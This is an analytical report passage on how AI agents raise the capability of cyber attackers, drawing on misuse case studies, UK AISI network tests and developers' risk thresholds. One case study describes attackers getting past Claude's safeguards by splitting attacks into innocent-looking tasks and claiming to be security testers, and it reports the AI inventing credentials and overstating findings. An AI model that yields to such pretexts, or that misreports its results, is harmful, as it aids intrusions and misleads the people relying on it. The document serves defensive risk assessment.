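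The study does show that the number of techniques an account uses is a poor guide to its user's skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Investigators who see many techniques can no longer assume that an experienced team used them. This finding is useful for identifying attackers, but it doesn't show what each of them could have done without AI.

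### A state-linked case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a state-linked group using AI. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

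The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. People kept control at a few points.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Very little | Chose the organisations |
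| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction |
| Exploit development and initial access | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, then used them | Approved the move to exploitation |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and other credentials, and tested where they worked | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Exfiltration | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |

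Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person worked for two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours to extract a database, and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one operator could in theory supervise roughly 20 to 30 such tasks at once.

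This fits the earlier description of a state operator, which is mainly short of labour. The AI let a few people work on many targets and sort stolen data that analysts would otherwise have had to sort. The group mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so there is little sign that it needed AI to invent new methods of attack.

AI also supplied coordination, which a table of gaps omits because coordination isn't a phase. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 after using 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study of 832 used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the way the group's system linked the phases and let the AI decide what to do next. They point out that ATT&CK has no category for this kind of coordination, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

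Anthropic reports that the attackers' AI, Claude, often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

It's hard to say how much GTG-1002 gained overall. If each hour of AI work replaced an hour of human work, an AI that did 80% to 90% of the work would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. But some of the AI's work was useless, and nobody knows how many intrusions the group would have achieved without AI. Anthropic's report also included no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that outside researchers could use to check its account.

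A more recent case shows AI saving labour in evading detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had started to detect its malware. If a product had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A capable state can already do this without AI, but each round takes its programmers' time.

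### Criminals with different gaps

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a British ransomware seller who apparently couldn't build or fix the complex parts of their malware without AI. The report calls this person GTG-5004 and says they had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. They used Claude to develop ransomware that could encrypt files, delete backup copies and avoid some security tools, and sold it in packages costing between $400 and $1,200.

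The seller needed help with malware development but not with lateral movement, because breaking into victims' networks was the buyers' job. In the 832 accounts, a seller like this would count toward the malware share but not the lateral movement share, however hard the buyers found that step.

The gain to the buyers is less clear, since they could already rent ransomware from other criminals. Anthropic's report doesn't say how many people bought the ransomware or whether anyone used it successfully.

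A later case shows how far AI could take a fairly unskilled criminal through a whole attack. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers looked for devices whose login pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS found no sign that they exploited flaws in the firewalls.

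AI wrote the attackers' tools, planned their attacks and gave them step-by-step instructions, which let them work on a scale that would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. In several organisations, they compromised the central system that manages user accounts. But they couldn't compile custom exploits, fix ones that failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan. When they met stronger defences, they moved on to easier victims.

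The AI therefore filled the attackers' gaps in planning and programming, but only partly filled those in exploit development and lateral movement. This fits the calculation that a novice, even with AI, has a low chance of completing any one attack. That low chance can still produce many successes because there are so many possible victims.

This case is unusually informative because the attackers left their plans, tools and notes on a server anyone could access, so AWS could see many of their failures. An AI company's logs may show that a user asked for an exploit but not whether it worked.

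More capable criminals may use AI to get the zero-days they lack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports finding a zero-day that well-known criminals planned to use against many victims. It would have let them get around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating.

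The zero-day supplied only one part of the attack, because using it required a valid username and password. Google may also have discovered it before the criminals could use it. The case therefore shows that AI probably helped them develop the exploit, but not that they could have completed the attack.

### What the records leave out

All 832 accounts in Anthropic's study belonged to people Anthropic had caught. The study also left out many banned accounts, because it selected those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Someone who asked two questions about a victim and left would therefore be less likely to appear in it than someone who spent a month writing malware.

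About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which is designed for programming, so it's not surprising that most of them wrote code. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers, like other users, most often use AI for research and solving technical problems. The February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also reported productivity gains in reconnaissance and social engineering. Anthropic's 69% therefore covers only one set of accounts and may be too high for attackers in general.

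An account also isn't the same as an attacker, because a group can have many accounts and one person can use several companies' models. The attackers in the FortiGate case used at least two AI services, one mainly for building tools and planning, and the other for extra help inside a particular network. A company that saw only their use of the first service might conclude that the attackers never used AI for lateral movement.

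Anthropic's individual case reports are even less representative. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report aren't typical misuse and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated operations directly, while people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. These cases show what some attackers can do with AI, but not how many work this way.

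The most capable states' use of AI is probably the hardest to detect. They can run open models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them, and ITPro's report on Russian operators retraining such models suggests some already do. GTG-1002 used an American company's service and got caught. A more careful state might avoid commercial services or use them only for work that looks harmless.

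An assessor who relied on these records would therefore know most about attackers who use commercial AI and hide it badly. A capable state could find AI useful and still not appear in the records. To judge the risk from such a state, an assessor has to rely more on the AI's test results and on what is known about the state's staff and methods.

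## Does the attacker's skill still matter when an AI agent can run the whole intrusion?

Technical skill matters much less once an AI agent can run a whole intrusion, at least against weakly defended networks. Skill still matters when defenders are monitoring the network. Attackers also differ in which AI models they can get, how much they can spend and what they want from a victim.

### Why attackers might converge

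If an agent is better than a novice in every phase, the novice's own ability is irrelevant. In the worked example, the novice's chance of success with AI was the product of the AI's five scores. As AI improves, the same happens to more capable attackers. If all five scores rise to 0.95, the better-of-two rule gives the novice, the criminal group and the state operator the same 77% chance of completing the attack.

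The three attackers' gains still differ because they start from different baselines. The novice gains 77 percentage points, the group 69 and the state 12. Under the either-succeeds rule, their chances of success are 82%, 92% and 98%, a narrow range compared with baselines that ran from 1 in 22,000 to 66%.

If the AI is weak in even one phase, the attacker's own skill can still make a large difference to the chance of success. If the AI scores 0.95 in four phases but only 0.2 in evasion, the better-of-two rule gives the novice a 16% chance, the group 49% and the state 73%. The whole difference comes from how well each can hide without the AI. The claim that skill no longer matters therefore depends on agents being good at every phase, including phases that most tests leave out.

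### RAND's test of agents

In RAND's randomised trial, people with chatbots almost never finished the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in fees. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

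Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do things that novices, and even fairly technical people, couldn't do with the chatbots of 2025. Novices used to rely on malicious code written by better programmers, but an agent can write and run such code on demand. RAND's researchers think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

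This comparison of agents with people doesn't show how novices would do with an agent. A novice might not notice that a process has stopped, or might believe an agent that wrongly reports success. The challenges also had known solutions and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think such challenges may soon be too easy to show differences between models, and they point out that tests of attack alone don't measure what AI does for defenders.

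One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. This makes the second model's test result look better than it should. It also means that an incomplete clean-up after a real intrusion could help the next attacker, even an unskilled one.

### AISI's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs longer tests that require an agent to take over a simulated company network. One is the 32-step network described earlier, called The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The third and hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

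| Network | Model | Results reported (2026) | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July to August | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
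| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

These results quickly made expert opinion out of date. The International AI Safety Report 2026 said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to the technology news site TechInformed. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model had also completed Cooling Tower for the first time.

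Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones, so the average number of steps completed is a more reliable measure. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. By the summer, the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

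The Zero Energy results are harder to attribute to chance. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on that network. The results also address an objection to the earlier tests, whose designers had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network had stronger security and no planted route. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public model to complete the test in 2026.

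Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "just over five hours" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) was the time of the fastest run.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. That is a fair description of the models' ability, but the network was also easier to attack than AISI had planned, because a misconfiguration gave the agents extra initial access to internal systems, though no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's conclusion that the agents in effect began with the network already compromised.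 Some Windows protections were also off, and the software lacked recent security updates.

### What the simulated networks leave out

None of these tests shows that an agent can break into a company from the internet and stay unnoticed. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alert. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond.

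Those omissions are serious for a novice, because getting in and avoiding detection were two of the novice's main gaps. A 12-out-of-12 result is therefore weak evidence of how a novice would do against a company with a good security team, though it is more relevant to companies without one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

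The missing first phase matters less for a criminal group because it can buy access to a network. But the tests also omit the end of the crime. The Zero Energy agents finished when they obtained a credential that gave them control of the research systems. A ransomware group would still have to find the valuable data, threaten the victim and get paid.

State operators often want to stay in a network for months, and a test that ends when the agent takes control doesn't measure whether it can stay there. A state's agent could complete Zero Energy in 15 hours and still be useless for espionage if defenders removed it the next day.

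Speed can sometimes replace stealth. AISI writes that a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" the defenders. A 42-hour attack that starts on Friday evening could be over before staff return on Monday, even if it sets off alerts all weekend. The NCSC thinks such attacks would be detectable, but Diario TI reports that detection helps only if defenders react in time. Outpacing defenders would suit a criminal who wants a quick ransom far better than a spy, so skill at hiding may lose its value sooner for such criminals than for spies.

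### Who can get the strongest models

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and most attackers can't get them in that form. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into exploits, provided it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI strengthened its protections for this reason.

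Access increasingly depends on who the user is. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's exploit-development scores for Astra in *Path to Astra* also come from special access, not the standard product. An assessor who applied those scores to a novice with an ordinary account would overestimate how much of that capability the novice could use.

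A capable state could instead train its own models or try to steal a developer's weights. A criminal group has fewer options, but it can pay for accounts and for specialists who know how to use them.

Competition between developers narrows the access gap. Mythos Preview's restricted release in April was supposed to give defenders a head start. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and later reported three.

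Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, narrow the gap further. Their developers can't monitor private copies, ban users or withdraw the models after release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

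AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suitable for a technical person without security training to ones for experts, and on a network called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks, but got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on The Last Ones. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

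The estimate understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag at running a whole attack. The model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models even then. Its lag on whole attacks must therefore be longer than seven months. Someone who needs an agent to do everything may have to wait longer than someone who needs help with one phase.

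Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. That was little more than three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was closer to that of Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. It was further behind at exploit development. CAISI found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average.

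The lag between closed and open-weight models varies, and past lags may not continue. AISI warns that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Still, the NCSC's Haigh, using a lag of four to six months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right, the safeguards on today's closed models will keep this level of ability from novices for months rather than years.

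### Money and computing power

Running an agent costs little compared with hiring a hacker. According to AISI, one attempt at The Last Ones with a 100-million-token budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at public prices. RAND's $1,000 ceiling for an OC1 operation would cover five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, if OpenAI allowed a novice to use the model that way.

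AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rises log-linearly with computing power, so each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly the same amount of progress. An attacker who spends 100 times as much as another therefore gets two such increments. This is far less than a hundredfold advantage, but it may be decisive on a hard network.

An attacker's budget matters more when the attacker targets many victims. At $168 each, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, far beyond RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 but well within the $1 million of OC3. Attackers who used to differ in their chance of success could therefore differ instead in how many attacks they can run.

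Attackers with money can also pay for repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. On an undefended network, a failed attempt costs only the fee for running the agent, but defenders who notice one attempt may block the rest.

Running a model privately requires expensive hardware. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even stored compactly, at four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. A novice would probably have to use someone else's servers, while a state can run the model on its own servers.

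### Choosing targets, hiding and profiting

Somebody also has to decide what to attack. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes a study by the two Israeli security companies, which found that agents could attack a clearly defined target quickly and cheaply but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. The later Astra models showed much more independence on Zero Energy, but AISI still gave them a single network and a single goal.

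A person who knows which company holds the data, or which of an agent's findings to believe, could therefore get more from the same agent. These skills are closer to a manager's than a programmer's. GTG-1002's operators, for example, had to check Claude's findings because some were invented.

Evasion is the technical phase with the best evidence of a remaining gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found a sharp overall increase in cyber capability, but the model scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to compromise fully hardened targets. One company's test isn't conclusive, but if evasion keeps lagging, an attacker's own ability to stay hidden will still affect the result, as in the example where the AI scored only 0.2.

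Staying hidden depends partly on what an attacker does outside the victim's network. AISI supplied the machine its agents attacked from, but a real attacker needs servers, accounts and payment methods that investigators can't trace to them. A state already has these, and a criminal group can rent them from suppliers it trusts. A novice who pays with a personal bank card may complete the intrusion but be identified through the payments and go to prison.

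A successful intrusion then has to be worth something to the attacker. In an invented example, the novice and the criminal group each have a 77% chance of completing an attack, but the novice makes money from one success in 20 and the group from 12 in 20. The novice therefore gets paid in about 4% of attacks and the group in about 46%. An intelligence service that steals research files doesn't need to sell them, but it needs analysts who understand them and officials who can act on them. A novice with the same files might not know who would want them.

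Attackers also differ in what they are willing to do. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, thinks fear of American retaliation will probably keep hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. If a state could already cause a power cut but chooses not to, a better agent doesn't remove its reason for holding back. The larger change may be among people who were always willing to do such harm but lacked the skill. The threat of retaliation also deters attackers less when nobody can identify them.

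States also differ in their willingness to attack, which a test of an AI model can't reveal. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, judged China highly likely to intend to use AI against critical British infrastructure, and the best placed to do so. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

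### Are attacker profiles still useful?

One view is that attacker profiles become less useful as agents improve. British ministers expressed a similar view in an open letter to businesses in April 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. They described a shift from attacks by a small pool of highly skilled criminals to attacks using tools that can replicate those skills, and expected attacks on companies of every size. If anyone can get an expert's abilities from a tool, a company learns little about how strong an attack will be from knowing who the attacker is.

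This view is most convincing for defenders. Haigh advised organisations to reduce the opportunities open to "any capable attacker (human or AI-assisted)", and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A company that fixes a flaw in its network protects itself against both a novice's agent and a state's agent, so it doesn't need to know which would have come first.

The other view is that profiles are still necessary but should describe attackers' access, money and aims more than their technical skill. Even if every attacker has the same chance of success, expected harm also depends on how many attacks they make and how much harm each one does. In an invented example, novices make 1,000 attacks that would each cost a victim $5,000, while a state makes ten that would each cost $50 million. If every attack has a 77% chance of success, the expected harm is $3.85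 million from the novices and $385 million from the state. Better agents alone would not make the two totals equal.

The second view has better support so far. The tests show convergence in the middle of an attack, on networks without active defenders, and mostly with models whose safeguards were off. AISI names initial access, safeguards, monitoring and active defenders as barriers that remain between its results and a real attack. But skill level alone is already a poor guide to what an attacker can do against a weakly defended company. A threshold like Amazon's, which refers to a "moderately skilled actor", no longer clearly separates that actor from a beginner with a good agent.

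A direct test would give novices and professionals the same agent and have both attack a network with a live security team. If they did equally well, assessors could drop technical skill from the profile for networks of that kind. If the professionals did better, the phases in which they outperformed the novices would show which skills still matter. AISI hasn't measured how much the Astra models help a human attacker, but according to Mathur, it plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. That should at least show whether agents can manage the first phase without help.

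## How should results for several attackers be combined into one risk judgement?

An assessor should probably keep a separate result for each attacker, set a limit for each, and use a rough total of the expected harm as a check. Two simpler approaches are to act on whichever attacker gains most, or to add up the extra harm from all attackers and look only at the total. The three approaches can lead to different decisions from the same uplift estimates.

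### From uplift to harm

The worked example gave each attacker's chance of completing an attack with and without the AI system. To estimate harm, the assessor also needs to know how many attacks each kind of attacker makes and how much damage a successful attack does. The attack and damage figures here are invented too, and the chances come from the better-of-two rule.

| | Novices | Criminal groups | State operator |
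|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attempts a year with AI | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.000045 | 0.087 | 0.658 |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.0162 | 0.146 | 0.658 |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $1 million | $100 million |

For each attacker:

Extra harm = (attempts with AI × chance with AI − attempts without AI × chance without AI) × harm per success

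The most important attacker depends on what the assessor measures.

| Measure | Novices | Criminal groups | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the chances of success | 360 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Difference between the chances (percentage points) | 1.6 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Extra successes a year | 162 | 58 | 13 |
| Extra harm a year | $1.6 million | $58 million | $1.3 billion |

Novices rank first by ratio and by number of extra successes, criminal groups rank first by difference, and the state ranks first by harm. The ranking by harm is the reverse of the ranking by ratio.

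### Acting on the largest uplift

Basing the risk judgement on the attacker with the largest uplift requires the least information. The assessor needs each attacker's chance of success with and without the AI, but not the number of attacks or the harm they do. This suits a developer that has trial results but little idea of how many attackers exist.

The approach fails when the attacker with the largest relative gain does little harm. A developer that used this ratio to judge risk would design its safeguards around novices, who account for about 0.1% of the extra harm in the example. It would also rely on the least stable number, since the novice's ratio depends on a tiny baseline that nobody can measure.

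A small uplift can add a lot of expected harm when the attacker does great harm, so the largest uplift is not a safe first screen. If AI let the state run 21 operations a year instead of 20, its uplift would be only 5%, but the extra operation would add $66 million of expected harm, more than the criminal groups' $58 million.

### Adding up the expected harm

In the example, the extra harm from all three attackers adds up to about $1.4 billion a year, including the effects of both efficacy uplift and volume uplift. A developer could compare this total with the benefits of releasing the system, such as the attacks that defenders would prevent by using it.

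The drawback is that the total depends heavily on each attacker's number of attempts and harm per success, which are the hardest inputs to find. The state accounts for 96% of the total here, but changing one or two inputs can make any of the attackers the largest contributor.

| Change to the example | Novices | Criminal groups | State operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 million | $58 million | $1.3 billion |
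| The state does $4 million of harm per success | $1.6 million | $58 million | $53 million |
| The state runs no extra operations | $1.6 million | $58 million | $0 |
| AI raises novices' attempts to 1 million | $162 million | $58 million | $1.3 billion |
| AI raises novices' attempts to 1 million, and each success does $100,000 of harm | $1.6 billion | $58 million | $1.3 billion |

None of these changes affects the AI system's test scores or any attacker's chance of success, so two assessors could agree about what the AI can do and still disagree about which attacker to worry about.

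The state's harm per success is especially uncertain. An intelligence service that steals research files may do damage that nobody notices for years, and economists could reasonably estimate its cost very differently. If the harm is below about $4.4 million per success, criminal groups would rank above the state.

An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one novice success in 1,000 hits something vital and does $1 billion of harm, while the rest still do $10,000 each. The average harm per success rises from $10,000 to about $1 million, and the novices' extra harm rises from $1.6 million to about $163 million. An assessor who based the average on a few hundred past cases would probably have seen no disaster.

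A simple sum also assumes that the attackers don't affect one another. If a criminal group sells an AI-built tool to novices, the assessor has to avoid counting the same attacks under both. Attackers can also make one another more successful by keeping defenders busy. If the novices' extra attacks raised the criminal groups' chance of evading detection from 0.6 to 0.7, the groups would complete about 24 more attacks a year, doing $24 million of harm. That is about 15 times as much as the harm from the novices' own attacks.

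### Setting a limit for each attacker

With separate limits, the assessor decides in advance how much extra harm from each kind of attacker is acceptable. Suppose the limits are $5 million a year for novices, $50 million for criminal groups and $500 million for the state. In the example, the groups and the state exceed their limits, so the developer has to reduce both risks before release.

Reporting results separately keeps one very uncertain estimate from obscuring the others. The finding about criminal groups holds whether the state's extra harm is $50 million or $5 billion. Separate results also help a developer choose safeguards. Blocking suspicious requests may stop most novices, but a state might steal the model itself, and preventing that requires better protection of the weights.

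Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) matches safeguards to attackers in this way. For AI that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that individuals and fairly small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends extending that argument to users backed by leading states.

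There is no obvious way to choose a separate limit for each type of attacker. If states and novices had the same limit, one extra state operation would count for more than everything novices do, but a state limit of $500 million seems lenient compared with a novice limit of $5 million.

The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the attackers. If half the criminal groups' extra harm came from ransomware and half from fraud, splitting them into two classes would give each class $29 million, and both would fall below the $50 million limit. Several results just below their limits could also add up to a large total. A limit on the total would catch both problems, even if the total is only a rough estimate.

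Separate limits also require assessors to tell the attackers apart. Anthropic concluded from its banned accounts that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well than they did. An assessor checking predictions against real attacks may not know whether an AI-run intrusion counts towards the limit for novices or the one for criminal groups.

### Which attackers do developers' thresholds cover?

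AI developers have mostly chosen which attackers to consider through the wording of their thresholds, often without naming any. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six member companies and found that they centred on AI that greatly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that can carry out a whole attack on its own. The thresholds generally did not cover highly skilled attackers.

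The table summarises the wordings of that time.

| Company and level | Attacker named | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Material help with finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
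| Meta | None | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network, automated use of critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or widespread economic damage from scams |
| Microsoft, medium | Low-skilled | Partly automating simple tasks for low-level phishing and similar attacks |
| Microsoft, high | Low to medium skill | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
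| Microsoft, critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Meaningful help for the low-skilled with major flaws, or new and effective strategies for experts against hardened targets |
| OpenAI, High | None | Removing bottlenecks to scaling up operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Producing zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or running new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help |

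Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to adding up expected harm across attackers, though it doesn't say how much harm counts as severe. Microsoft's critical level comes closest to setting a separate limit for each attacker, because help for either kind of attacker is enough to reach it. Meta defines outcomes instead of attackers, but this still gives more weight to some attackers than others. For example, its outcome about scams mainly concerns criminals, and none of its three outcomes clearly covers long-term spying.

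Most of these thresholds could miss the largest risk in the worked example, which is the state running twice as many ordinary operations. Microsoft's expert clause requires new strategies, and the state is only doing more of what it already did. Amazon's threshold concerns someone much less skilled than a state. OpenAI's High level fits better because it concerns scaling up, and Google DeepMind's would apply if the assessor counted the extra operations as added harm.

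Of the six, only Amazon's wording specifies a baseline for measuring the AI's help, which is "other publicly available research or tools". That baseline suits an attacker working alone but not a criminal group that buys private exploits or a state that has its own.

### More recent wordings

Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days after the Forum published its report. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic describes tiers for cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a Californian law on AI transparency.

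The policy's weapons thresholds show how specific a cyber threshold could be. For known weapons, the attacker is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it doesn't rise with each new release.

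Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) counts only cyber help beyond what is already widely available, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. But the Critical level still had much the same meaning that November, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

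OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, does name an attacker. It divides cyber risk into three tiers. Tier 2 resembles the High level but specifies substantial uplift to "small organizations", which sound more like criminal groups than novices or states. Neither tier 2 nor tier 3 gives a baseline for cyber, whereas the matching tier for biological and chemical weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

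The same document's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In the worked example, AI adds $1.3 billion a year to the expected harm from the state, but no single incident would meet the $1 billion threshold because each successful operation causes only $100 million of damage.

Another option is to compare the cost of using AI with the cost of hiring people. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI systems, includes a sample tier for AI that can carry out damaging attacks for no more than the cost of human experts. An AI reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR doesn't present the template as its ideal framework. The tier isn't specific to any attacker, but the comparison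 makes most sense for attackers who could afford to hire experts. A novice with $1,000 couldn't afford an expert, or an AI that costs as much as one.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's 2026 assessment of Astra is an example of using a threshold that names no attacker. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August that, based on internal evaluations and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, which means it can find and exploit new flaws in many hardened systems largely on its own, given suitable tools and access.

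The threshold describes what the model can do, whoever uses it. The implied attacker is anyone who can get the model, the tools and the access, and can give the model a goal. The threshold doesn't measure how much the model would add to what that attacker can already do. The rating would be the same even if a novice gained a great deal from the model and a state with its own exploit developers gained little.

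This let OpenAI strengthen its safeguards without first estimating what novices, criminals and states could already do. The approach is also reasonable for a model that needs so little human skill. But the rating alone doesn't show which safeguards matter most or how much harm they would prevent.

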